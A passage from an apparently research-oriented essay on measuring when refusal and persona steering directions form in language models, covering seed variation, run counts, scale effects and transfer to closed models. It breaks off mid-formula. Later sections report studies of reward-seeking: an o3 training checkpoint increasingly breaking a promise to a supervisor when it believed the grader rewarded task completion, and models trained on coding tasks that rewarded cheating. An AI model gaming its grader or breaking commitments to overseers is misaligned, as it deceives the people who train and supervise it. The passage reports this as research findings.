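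Coordinates also drift within a run. In one Pythia model, the rotation between step 3,000 and the final step was about half as large as the typical rotation between seeds. This is a single pair of checkpoints from a tiny model, but similar drift could explain some of the difference between the first and final persona vectors in OLMo 3, which had a cosine of only 0.3. It can't explain all of it, because the early vectors steered the finished assistant without any rotation. Fitting a rotation between the two OLMo 3 checkpoints would show how much of the difference remains.

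Paired runs start in the same coordinates, but those coordinates can drift apart during training. The experimenter therefore needs to fit a rotation between the two runs' coordinates before treating a low cosine between the "with" and "without" directions as evidence that the data changed the direction.

### Do seeds agree on the date?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds per size. Models from different seeds did not steadily become more alike:

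- Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token.
- From step 16 to 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they diverged as they began to use context, even though each one's predictions kept improving.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again. This happened faster in larger models, while the smallest hardly converged at all.

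Models trained from different seeds disagreed most on rare words and on content words, such as nouns and verbs. On rare words, they agreed less after training than before it. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may have influenced the early phases.

The study measured predictions, so steering directions may follow a different schedule. Still, steps 256 to 2,000 are a poor time to compare directions from two runs, because a difference there might disappear later. The first working persona vectors in OLMo 3 came from about step 3,000. If OLMo 3 goes through similar phases, a vector that appears slightly earlier in one seed than in another could easily reflect the same temporary divergence between runs.

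The timing of some behaviours is fairly repeatable. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes developed at similar times in ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters. The models' final overall scores on two tests also varied little, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points. But scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points, so a stable average can hide large differences between categories. The same could be true of a refusal direction averaged over many kinds of harm.

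### How many runs does a comparison need?

Chang and colleagues estimated how far one model's average failure rate typically falls from the average for its data recipe. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. With n pretraining runs and m post-training runs on each, the standard error of a recipe's average is

error = √(2.7²/n + 2.1²/(n × m))

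For one model, this gives about 3.4 points (3.44 with unrounded inputs). With three pretraining runs and one post-training run on each, it falls to 3.44/√3 = 1.99 points.

The difference between two recipes includes the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single recipe. The last column shows the smallest difference outside the range that chance alone would produce 95% of the time (1.96 standard errors).

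| Pretraining runs per recipe | Error for one recipe | Error for the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 9.5 points |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.81 | 5.5 points |
| 12 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 2.8 points |

A true effect equal to the value in the last column would still be missed half the time. To be detected four times out of five, an effect has to be about 1.4 times that value, or roughly 8 points with three runs per recipe.

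Extra post-training runs are a poor substitute for extra pretraining runs. Four post-training runs on one base model leave an error of 2.93 points, while two base models with one post-training run each leave 2.43. Even unlimited post-training runs on one base model would leave the 2.7 points that come from pretraining.

These errors are on the judge's scale. The judge counted 53% of answers as failures to refuse, but a human audit suggested the true figure was nearer 28%. On harmless prompts, the error for one model was larger, at 4.51 points, so a comparison of two single models would need a difference of about 12.5 points.

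The table gives a rough idea of which earlier results chance could explain, although those results used other models and measures. Adding refusal dialogues to SafeLM's pretraining lowered harmful compliance by 8.5 points, which chance could plausibly produce with one run per condition. The 18-point effect of early reflections on dilemmas is harder to explain by chance, and the 42-point gap between models trained on stories about good and bad AI is much harder still.

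### Existence, onset, angle and effect

One run can show that a direction can form without refusal data, provided the corpus is clean and the direction passes its controls. Showing that it doesn't form takes more runs. If the direction appears in none of three runs, it could still appear in up to 63% of such runs (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)). If it appears in none of ten, that limit falls to 26%.

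Three runs per condition may be enough to compare onsets if the data shift the time of onset by a large factor. If the data had no effect, the chance that all the runs with refusals would reach onset before all the runs without them would be 1 in 20 with three runs per condition and 1 in 70 with four. The checkpoints must also be close enough together to show the order of the onsets.

Comparing directions between conditions by angle requires at least three runs in each condition, all aligned by the same method. The angle between a "with" run and a "without" run is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the angles between runs on the same data. One run is enough to measure the angle between a base model's direction and its own assistant's, but not to show how typical that angle is. The cosine of 0.155 for refusal in OLMo 3 comes from a single run.

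Three runs per condition are enough to detect a behavioural effect of about 8 points or more, but an effect of about 4 points needs twelve. The experiment has three conditions: with refusals, without refusals, and with a placebo. At 1.7B parameters, it would take about 7,200 GPU-hours with three runs per condition and nearly 29,000 with twelve.

More runs reduce chance error but can't correct a flaw that all the runs share. Chang and colleagues also measured a harmfulness direction at the last token of each request. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation along the direction. Most of the harmful requests used to find the direction ended in a word, while most of the harmless ones ended in something else, such as a full stop. Within a data recipe, these runs agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.99, because their directions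 all reflected the same punctuation cue.

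## Which findings change with model size and training length?

Minder and colleagues found that training on reflections early made a large difference to moral choices in 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, but almost none in their first experiment, which used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Both experiments compared an early model, trained on reflections from the first token, with a late model, trained on them only in midtraining, and a plain model, never trained on them. The table gives the early model's lead in percentage points.

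| Test and comparison | 1.7B on 100 billion tokens | 3B on 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, over the late model | 4 | 19 |
| Moral dilemmas, over the plain model | 2 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions, over the late model | 7 | 14 |
| Hard constitution questions, over the plain model | 6 | 18 |
| All constitution questions, over the plain model | 11 | 12 |

The gap in jailbreak resistance hardly changed, and the late model did at least as well as the early one in both experiments. The small experiment alone would have led to the right conclusion about jailbreaks, but also to the wrong conclusion that early reflections do nothing for moral dilemmas. It would not have shown the shift in value priorities either, because all five small models ranked values much as the plain 3B model did.

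Each condition had only one pretraining run, so chance could account for some of the change. Chang and colleagues estimated the run-to-run error for refusals. If the error on the dilemmas is similar, a change in the gap would have to exceed about 13.5 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the observed changes were 15 and 16 points. The comparison is rough because the error estimate comes from a different test, but it suggests that the growth is probably real.

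### Why a null result in a small model is weak evidence

Sometimes a test is so hard that small models score close to chance, and their scores can't differ much whatever the models learned in pretraining. The constitution questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The plain 1.7B model scored 26%, and on the hard questions four of the five small models scored 27–29%.

The dilemmas are harder to explain this way. The small models chose the risky action 63–67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, so they had a preference that the reflections didn't change. Perhaps a 1.7B model can learn to write the reflections without applying the values in them to an unfamiliar choice.

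A small calculation shows how little a null result can tell us. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of existing in large models. If it exists, a small experiment detects it only 20% of the time, and if it doesn't, the experiment gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After a null result, the chance that the effect exists is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

The experiment lowered the estimate by only four points. If it could detect 90% of real effects, the same null result would lower the estimate to about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why a null result should come with evidence that the model could have shown the effect.

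### Size and training length changed together

Minder and colleagues attribute the growing gains to "pretraining budget", an accurate term because they changed several things at once. The larger models had 1.8 times as many parameters and trained on five times as many tokens, so they used about nine times the compute. Their layout was based on Llama 3.2 instead of SmolLM2, and they trained on reflections for about 51 million documents instead of 10 million. The peak learning rate and batch size stayed the same.

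Differences between model families can look like effects of size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested how well a model's activations predict whether its answer will be correct, beyond what the question's wording already predicts. On two sets of trivia questions, the activations helped far more in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3 1.7B. But going from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B changed the result by less than two points, so size probably doesn't explain Llama's advantage.

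Training a 1.7B model on 500 billion tokens and a 3B model on 100 billion would fill in the missing combinations. The released 3B checkpoints could provide most of the second combination with less compute. They include step 50,000, after about 98 billion tokens, when the early model had trained on about 10 million annotated documents, as many as the small model did in total. An experimenter could take the early and plain models at that step, lower the learning rate to zero over another 5,000 steps, and apply the usual post-training. The extra pretraining would take about 125 GPU-hours per model.

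If the early model then led by only about 2 points on the dilemmas, the longer training or the additional reflections must account for most of the later gain, but size or layout would be the better explanation if it already led by nearly 18. We can't tell which from the base models' scores. The early model's lead on the dilemmas averaged 3.9 points during pretraining and didn't grow with training length until fine-tuning widened it.

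### Learning phases that recur across scales

Other aspects of training look much the same in small and large models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models covered two training corpora and three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV).

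The researchers compared each model's word predictions with simple statistics from its training text, including n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability uses only counts to estimate how likely a word is after the previous n − 1 words. With n = 1, it is the word's frequency. In every kind of model, predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer sequences of up to five words. The predictions of larger models later moved further away from the simplest statistics. Word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words.

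This is good evidence that training follows a common order, but weaker evidence that steering directions develop in one, because a model could closely match the statistics of ordinary words while its handling of rare requests changed a lot. The test sentences also excluded text that a classifier rated as likely to be toxic, which is the text one would check for rudeness or malice. The Mamba and RWKV models trained on only about 2.1 billion tokens, a sixth of what OLMo 3 7B had trained on when its first persona vectors worked.

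### How often small runs rank data correctly

Developers often choose pretraining data by training small models on several candidate datasets and keeping the one that does best. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, built the suite of that name to measure how often this works. Besides the 1B models, the suite has 13 smaller sizes, down to 4 million parameters, for each of its 25 data recipes. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the 1B models:

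decision accuracy = (pairs with the same winner at both sizes) / (all pairs)

Models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two data recipes about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They chose the wrong recipe in about 60 of the 300 possible pairs. The method is useful for choosing data because the small models used only about 2% of the compute of the 1B models. But a one-in-five chance of getting the direction wrong is high for a claim about one particular pair of runs.

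The average also covers large differences between tests. Small models gave useful rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were little better than guesses until the 1B models themselves were partly trained. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several sizes and extrapolating it. For the same compute, none gave better decisions than ranking the recipes at one size. The trend lines of different recipes often crossed, although noise in the scores makes real crossings hard to identify.

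In DataDecide, small models ranked data recipes more accurately when the recipes had widely different effects and repeated runs gave similar scores. A refusal experiment changes only a small part of the data, so its recipes may well be harder to rank than whole web corpora. DataDecide used 100 training tokens per parameter at every size, so larger models also trained for longer, and the effects of size and training length can't be separated.

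Results can change even without changing the model's size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, and the other version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from a single training update, which changes the loss on validation text by approximately

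Δ loss ≈ −η (g_val · g) + ½ η² gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g and g_val are the gradients on the training and validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how much the training text helps, and the second measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose g_val · g is 3 and gᵀHg is 20 for dataset A, while the values for dataset B are 2 and 4. At η = 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.125 and B by 0.095. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.2 and B by 0.32, so B becomes the better dataset.

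Wang and colleagues recommend training small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and individually tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. Such a low rate would be a poor choice for studying steering directions, because a model that has hardly moved from its initial weights probably can't write coherent text or refuse anything. Repeating the smallest pair of runs at a second ordinary learning rate would show whether the conclusion depends on the learning rate.

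### Converting an onset from one run to another

The first working persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B came after 13 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, so this was 0.22% of the way through. In a 100-billion-token run, the same fraction would be only 0.22 billion tokens, while 13 billion tokens would be 13% of the run. An experimenter who matches the fraction when the token count is what matters, or the reverse, could put all the early checkpoints in the wrong place.

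The table shows other possible conversions for the 1.7B run on 100 billion tokens, which processed about 2 million tokens per update, compared with 4 million in OLMo 3.

| Quantity to match | OLMo 3 7B at onset | Same point in the 1.7B run | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of training | 0.22% | 0.22 billion tokens | 0.22% |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.9 | 3.2 billion | 3.2% |
| Updates | about 3,000 | 6 billion | 6% |
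| Tokens | 13 billion | 13 billion | 13% |
| Compute | 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations | 54 billion | 54% |
| Loss | has to be measured | probably after 13 billion | unknown |

The earliest and latest of these dates differ by a factor of almost 250.

Matching by fraction of training makes the least sense for changes that begin early. The first 13 billion tokens of training are the same whether the run will stop at 100 billion or 6 trillion, unless the planned length changes the learning rate or the data early on. In the schedule that Minder and colleagues used, the learning rate rises for 3,000 updates, stays constant, and falls to zero over the last tenth of training. Two such runs with the same model and document order but different lengths would be trained the same way until the learning rate began to fall in the shorter one. Matching by fraction is more useful for changes near the end, when the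 learning rate falls and midtraining data are added.

Matching by tokens assumes that the amount of text matters most. This is plausible if a steering direction forms once the model has trained on enough examples of a trait, but a larger model may need fewer examples. Matching by compute accounts for model size but assumes that a model four times as large needs only a quarter of the text, which nobody has shown for steering directions.

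Matching by loss comes closest to comparing what the models have learned. A small model normally has a higher loss than a large one after the same number of tokens, so it reaches a given loss later. The experimenter has to measure both models on the same held-out text. If their tokenizers differ, the loss per token isn't comparable, and bits per byte is better:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / (number of bytes in the text)

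Two models with equal loss can still have different abilities, so this is a better guess and not a law.

Learning-rate warm-up may also explain when OLMo 3 first gives a usable vector. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 updates, or 8.4 billion tokens. Both checkpoints that gave no usable vector, at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, come from this warm-up, and the next checkpoint that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested gave one. The timing may be a coincidence, but two small runs, one with a short warm-up and one with a long warm-up, would show whether the onset moves.

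Runs of several sizes can distinguish most of these possibilities. Suppose the number of tokens at onset, T, depends on the number of parameters, N, as

T = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants to estimate. If b = 0, every size reaches onset after the same number of tokens. If b = 1, every size needs the same compute, and if b = −1, the same number of tokens per parameter. Matching by loss should give a value above 0. Two sizes are enough to estimate b, but a curve with two constants can fit any two points exactly, so only a third size can show whether the formula works.

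### The floor that small models set

Small models have the same limit as early checkpoints. If a model can't produce coherent text that shows the trait, the experimenter has no persona vector to test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could have had this problem even with a finished 7B model if they had used different prompts. For the evil persona in OLMo 3, 72% of the pairs of continuations passed their filter when the prompt described a character, compared with 28% for short stories and 14% for dialogues. At that rate, 100 dialogue prompts yield about 14 usable pairs, and a smaller model would probably yield fewer.

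This floor can produce a false relationship between size and onset. If a 400M-parameter model takes longer to become coherent than a 3B model, its first usable vector will come later too, even if both models formed the direction at the same time. Some traits, such as humour, may never rise above the floor in the smaller model. In that case, the experimenter should record the onset as "not measurable" and exclude it when estimating b, instead of treating it as very late.

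Small models can also fail to complete a refusal they have started. Kazei steered Qwen3 1.7B towards refusing factual questions that it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Every answer then started like a refusal, but only about a third became complete refusals, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the opening words without any steering gave the same result. Counting opening phrases would therefore give a refusal rate of 100%, while judging whole answers would give about 33%. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals under strong steering but only 30–40% under weaker steering, so size isn't the only factor. An experiment across sizes should report both rates.

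One way to measure below the floor is to use probabilities instead of generated text. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' success rates on two programming tests were useless for ranking data, but that the probability they gave to the correct programs ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests. For a steering direction, the experimenter could write a rude and a polite reply to the same message and calculate

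m = log p(rude reply) − log p(polite reply)

Suppose the log-probabilities of the rude reply and the other reply are −42 and −38 without steering, so m = −4, and −40 and −41 with steering, so m = 1. The vector has made the rude reply more likely relative to the other, although the model might be unable to write either reply itself. Random vectors have to go through the same test. Success would show that the direction affects predictions. This is a weaker claim than saying it steers behaviour, so the effect on predictions needs a separate onset date.

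Probabilities don't solve every problem of scale. The small models' near-chance scores on the hard constitution questions were already based on them.

### A minimum design

A study that makes a claim about scale should use at least three model sizes, spaced widely enough to show a trend, with each size trained both with and without the chosen data. For an onset study, 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 billion parameters would work, provided a pilot run shows that the smallest model can express the trait. All the models should use the same architecture family, data order, batch size and warm-up. The experimenter trains the two smaller sizes, then writes down a prediction for the largest before training it.

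Suppose the direction appears after 20 billion tokens in the 0.5B model and after 14 billion in the 1.5B model (invented figures). Tripling the size multiplies the onset by 0.7, so b ≈ 0.32 and the predicted onset at 4.5B is 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 billion tokens. Applied to the 1.5B onset, the simple rules give 14 billion for equal tokens, 4.7 billion for equal compute and 42 billion for equal tokens per parameter.

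The prediction also needs a range. If onset varies by about 10% between runs, comparing the predicted and observed onsets with one run per size has an error of about √6 × 10%, or 24%. The 95% range is then roughly 6 to 16 billion tokens, which rules out the equal-compute and equal-tokens-per-parameter rules but not the equal-tokens rule. With three runs per size, the range narrows to about 7.4 to 12.9 billion tokens and rules out all three. Checkpoints have to be about a billion tokens apart or closer for this to work.

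Training every model on 60 billion tokens would be enough to test all these predictions. With two data conditions and three runs per size, the design would take about 11,000 GPU-hours if training were as efficient as in the 1.7B runs by Minder and colleagues. The 4.5B models would account for more than two-thirds of that time. A study of late effects, such as the finished assistant's choices, would also need to train one model size for two different lengths.

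The written prediction should include the test, the threshold, the range and the result that would count as a failure. This matters even more for behaviour than for onset, because results from only two sizes fit many different trends. Given the dilemma results, another ninefold increase in compute could raise the early model's lead from 18 points to 34, if it grows by the same amount again, or leave it near 18, if it has levelled off. Minder and colleagues say they are already working on larger models, so they could still commit to one of these predictions before they see the results.

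## What can a small replication show about a closed frontier model?

A small replication directly supports claims only about the models in the experiment. Applying its result to a closed frontier model requires assuming that the two training runs are alike in whatever produced the result. How similar the runs must be depends on the claim.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a small model trained on text without refusals still develops a working refusal direction, so refusal directions *can form without* refusal data. This refutes the universal claim that every model with a refusal direction got it from refusal data:

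for every model m: m has a refusal direction → m trained on refusals

A single small model that forms the direction without training on refusals is enough to show that such training isn't necessary, even if the model doesn't resemble a frontier model. But it doesn't show where a particular closed model's direction came from. The closed model almost certainly trained on refusals, and they may have produced its direction even though another route exists. To argue that it would have formed the direction without them, we would need to know that its corpus contained whatever the small model learned from, and that it would have learned the same thing.

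A finding that certain data are enough to produce a behavior holds only in a particular setting. For example, the reflections that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining had little effect on moral choices until fine-tuning used matching answers. The finding carries over to a frontier model only if that model had the same kind of data, a sufficient dose of it and the same supporting conditions, and no later training stage undid the effect. Doses are hard to compare because nobody knows whether the number of tokens or their share of the corpus matters. Ten million tokens of refusals make up 0.01% of a 100-billion-token run but 0.0001% of a 10-trillion-token run. Even if all these conditions matched, the replication would not show that these data caused the frontier model's behavior, because other data in its larger corpus might also have been enough.

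Claims that data are *necessary* transfer worst. If a small model without refusals never forms the direction, the frontier model needed refusals only if it had no substitute for them. A larger and more varied corpus offers more substitutes, and so does reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

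reward = helpfulness × safety

An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A model could in principle learn to decline from this reward alone, without a single example of a refusal. (OpenAI's models do get examples as well.)

A claim about *when* a direction forms carries over from the small run to the frontier run only if both have the same stages and a similar order of data, and there is a rule for converting tokens between them. Different rules can place the same event at very different points in training. A claim about the order of events, such as "persona vectors work before refusal directions do", needs no conversion, so it is more likely to hold. It could still fail if the frontier developer mixed assistant conversations into the first day of pretraining.

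Claims about geometry need the most careful wording. A vector found in one model never carries over to a separately trained one, because the two use different coordinates, but relations between vectors might. Lu and colleagues compared where the same characters fell along each model's main axes of variation. Positions on the first axis, which roughly matches the assistant axis, had correlations above 0.92 across Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On the third axis, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's positions were almost unrelated to either model's. Many models may therefore share broad features of the geometry but not finer ones. All three models are open, so this is only indirect evidence about closed ones.

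### Where the training differs

The most obvious mismatch is the training corpus. Yuan and colleagues write that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in architecture, general ability, pretraining data and post-training data, but they don't describe the corpora or say how much chatbot-written or assistant-style text each contains. Olmo 3's developers do publish such figures, and their model trained on billions of tokens of instruction data before post-training. A closed model may have trained on much more or much less. An experimenter who uses only text from before ChatGPT, to exclude assistant dialogues, makes the small model's corpus differ from the closed model's by an amount no outsider can measure.

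The safety data have changed too. Small experiments usually pair harmful requests with short refusals. GPT-5's fine-tuning examples teach three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests something else. The older o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, depending heavily on how the request was worded. It gave full technical details for setting off a firework material when the request sounded like an engineering question, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. In GPT-5, the average over "harmful" prompts would mix refusals with partial answers, so the resulting vector might not match the refusal direction of a small chat model.

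Both OpenAI models also reason about a written policy before they answer. In one example, o3's reasoning includes the words "Under policy we must refuse". The standard recipe for a refusal direction uses activations from just before the answer, which in a small chat model is the end of the prompt. A reasoning model can produce a long passage of reasoning between the prompt and the answer, and the decision may already be stated by the end of that passage. An experimenter would have to measure activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning to know which position matches the small model.

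Midtraining is another stage that most small replications leave out or simplify. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* treats it as part of a "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning the alignment-relevant properties a model has when heavy reinforcement learning starts, acquired from pretraining, midtraining and some initial fine-tuning. The small refusal and persona experiments mostly end around this point, when a frontier model still has a large part of its training left.

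### What heavy reinforcement learning could change

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this by building base models that differ in how likely they are to produce a target behaviour, then giving them the same kind of training. If the behaviour has probability p and the model writes n answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one of them shows it is

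1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a base model shows a behaviour with probability p in each answer, the chance that at least one of 16 answers shows it is about 15% for p = 1% but only 0.16% for p = 0.01%. A test with one answer to each of 50 prompts could easily miss the behaviour in both models, since the chance of seeing none is about 61% for the first and over 99% for the second. Yet training would have almost a hundred times as many chances to reinforce the behaviour in the first model. Geodesic discusses similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A small replication would therefore need to match the frontier model's probabilities before reinforcement learning, which only the developer can measure.

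Differences in pretraining text can also survive reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems. Two models trained with the same rewards could therefore handle harmful requests differently because they learned different strategies in pretraining.

The variety of the training tasks also matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the automated grader rewards and providing it. *Physics of RL*, an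 earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis. With more varied training in that model, this strategy could start out rarer and still dominate by the end.

An example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose 1,000 updates all use one kind of task. A habit that works only on that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader can each be useful up to 1,000 times, so whichever is more common at the start has the advantage. If the updates are split evenly across 20 kinds of task, each narrow habit can be useful at most 50 times, while the general strategy can still be useful up to 1,000 times.

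A small run with one source of safety examples could therefore produce a model that refuses because it recognises harm, while a frontier run produces one that refuses partly because it expects a grader to reward refusing. This is speculation, and the framework does not single out refusal. If it happens, the two models could behave alike even though their refusal directions have different origins.

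### A controlled pair beside two production models

OpenAI has published one comparison that tests how well a controlled experiment predicts the behaviour of production models. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The two had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and general post-training recipe. One was trained to either comply or refuse, and the other was trained with the newer "safe-completions" method, which has three kinds of response. They then made the same comparison between two production models, o3, which had the older safety training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the newer training.

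The human evaluation used 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, taken from ChatGPT traffic. Automated graders scored about 9,000 safety-related prompts, plus 620 about biological risks.

| Measure | Controlled pair: old → new method | Production pair: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| How often people found each model's answer more helpful | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |
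| Clearly unsafe answers, rated by people | down by 33% | down by 50% |
| Safety on malicious prompts, automated | about the same | up 10 points |
| Safety on biological risks, automated | about the same | much higher |

The controlled pair predicted the gain in helpfulness almost exactly (23 points, compared with 24). It would not have predicted the safety gain on malicious prompts. GPT-5's other improvements could account for that gain, or, as the researchers suggest, the new method may work better in a stronger model. The production comparison can't separate these explanations, which is why a controlled pair is needed.

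This is encouraging evidence for transfer, but only between closely related models. The controlled models came from the same company and used a production-like recipe, whereas a 1.7B model trained at a university shares almost none of that. OpenAI had already adopted the method for GPT-5 when it published the comparison, and a company is less likely to publish a case where its own experiment predicted badly. The study measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether a steering direction would transfer equally well.

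### Inside one closed training run

Outsiders can sometimes study unreleased checkpoints by arrangement with the developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that had no safety training, to test whether the model increasingly acted on what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

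Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would have looked like a test. Instead, they changed its beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The measurement is the difference between the copies:

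gap = (rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. At an early checkpoint, the two copies broke it 40% and 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, they broke it 87% and 9% of the time, widening the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's usual rate, so the documents mainly made the model honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

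Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests, and the researchers don't know why.

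The study provides good evidence about timing inside a closed run, which no small replication could have provided. Its evidence of cause is weaker because OpenAI had no parallel run with different rewards. It also covers only one run and measures behaviour rather than directions. An OpenAI co-author did most of the training for the study, so a similar collaboration may not require the developer to share any weights.

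Developers have the checkpoints to track representations too. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (its published safety report on the model) describes probes that distinguish training environments where cheating is easy from those where it isn't. The distinction grew during training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. An onset study needs this kind of measurement. No developer seems to have published an equivalent for refusal or persona directions that compares the base and post-trained versions of its own closed model. Lu and colleagues, whose team included Anthropic researchers, used Google's open Gemma 2 to compare a base model with its chat version.

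### When the open stand-in disagrees

The o3 result also offers a rare chance to compare an open model with a closed one. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. A researcher with access only to Olmo could have concluded that this kind of training doesn't make models more responsive to graders, which would have been wrong for o3.

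The failure could come from the method. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result in a new model might only mean that the recipe doesn't suit it. Olmo's reinforcement learning may also have been too short, or its tasks too uniform, to favour attention to the grader.

Their own experiments suggest that the kind of training matters. They tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The average gap in favour of the grader on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Open models can therefore show the effect when the training rewards it strongly enough, though its size varies a lot between models.

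Another replication had mixed results. OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness improves a model's behaviour well beyond those scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, didn't know OpenAI's environments or data, so they made their own. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. If they had tried only one of the other models, they might have doubted a result that holds in GPT-OSS-20B.

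### Testing predictions on the finished model

A small replication is more useful if it leads to a prediction that someone can check on the frontier model. Which predictions they can check depends on their access to that model.

| Prediction from small models | With the finished weights | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness and refusal are separate directions | Add each one and compare the effects | Only indirectly: ask whether requests are harmful and compare the answers with its refusals |
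| More varied refusals are harder to ablate | Ablate the direction and count the remaining refusals | Measure how varied the refusals are, but not the effect of ablation |
| The base model's direction still affects the assistant | Possible if the base weights are available too | Not possible |
| The direction appeared in midtraining | Not possible without checkpoints | Not possible |

For the second prediction, an outsider could send 1,000 harmful requests and look at how the refusals begin. If 900 of them open with the same word, the stable rank that Labunets used is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the small-model result predicts a concentrated direction that is easy to ablate. Only someone with the weights can test that prediction. The outsider also sees only the finished model's wording, and its training examples could have been more varied.

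Fine-tuning access lies in between. The method used on o3 requires fine-tuning a model and reading its outputs, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations. An outsider could use it on any closed model whose developer permits that kind of training, though the result would describe the finished model and not its training history.

A developer with the weights from before and after a training stage can also compare the two models' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. The same method might show whether a safety stage gave the model a general tendency to refuse. But the result is for fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and a frontier model's post-training covers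 far more.

It may even be possible to approximate some missing checkpoints. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the largest component of the change in each weight matrix accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. They also describe its development during training as linear. If W₀ is a weight matrix before reinforcement learning and C is this component of the total change, a rough estimate of the matrix after a fraction s of the stage is

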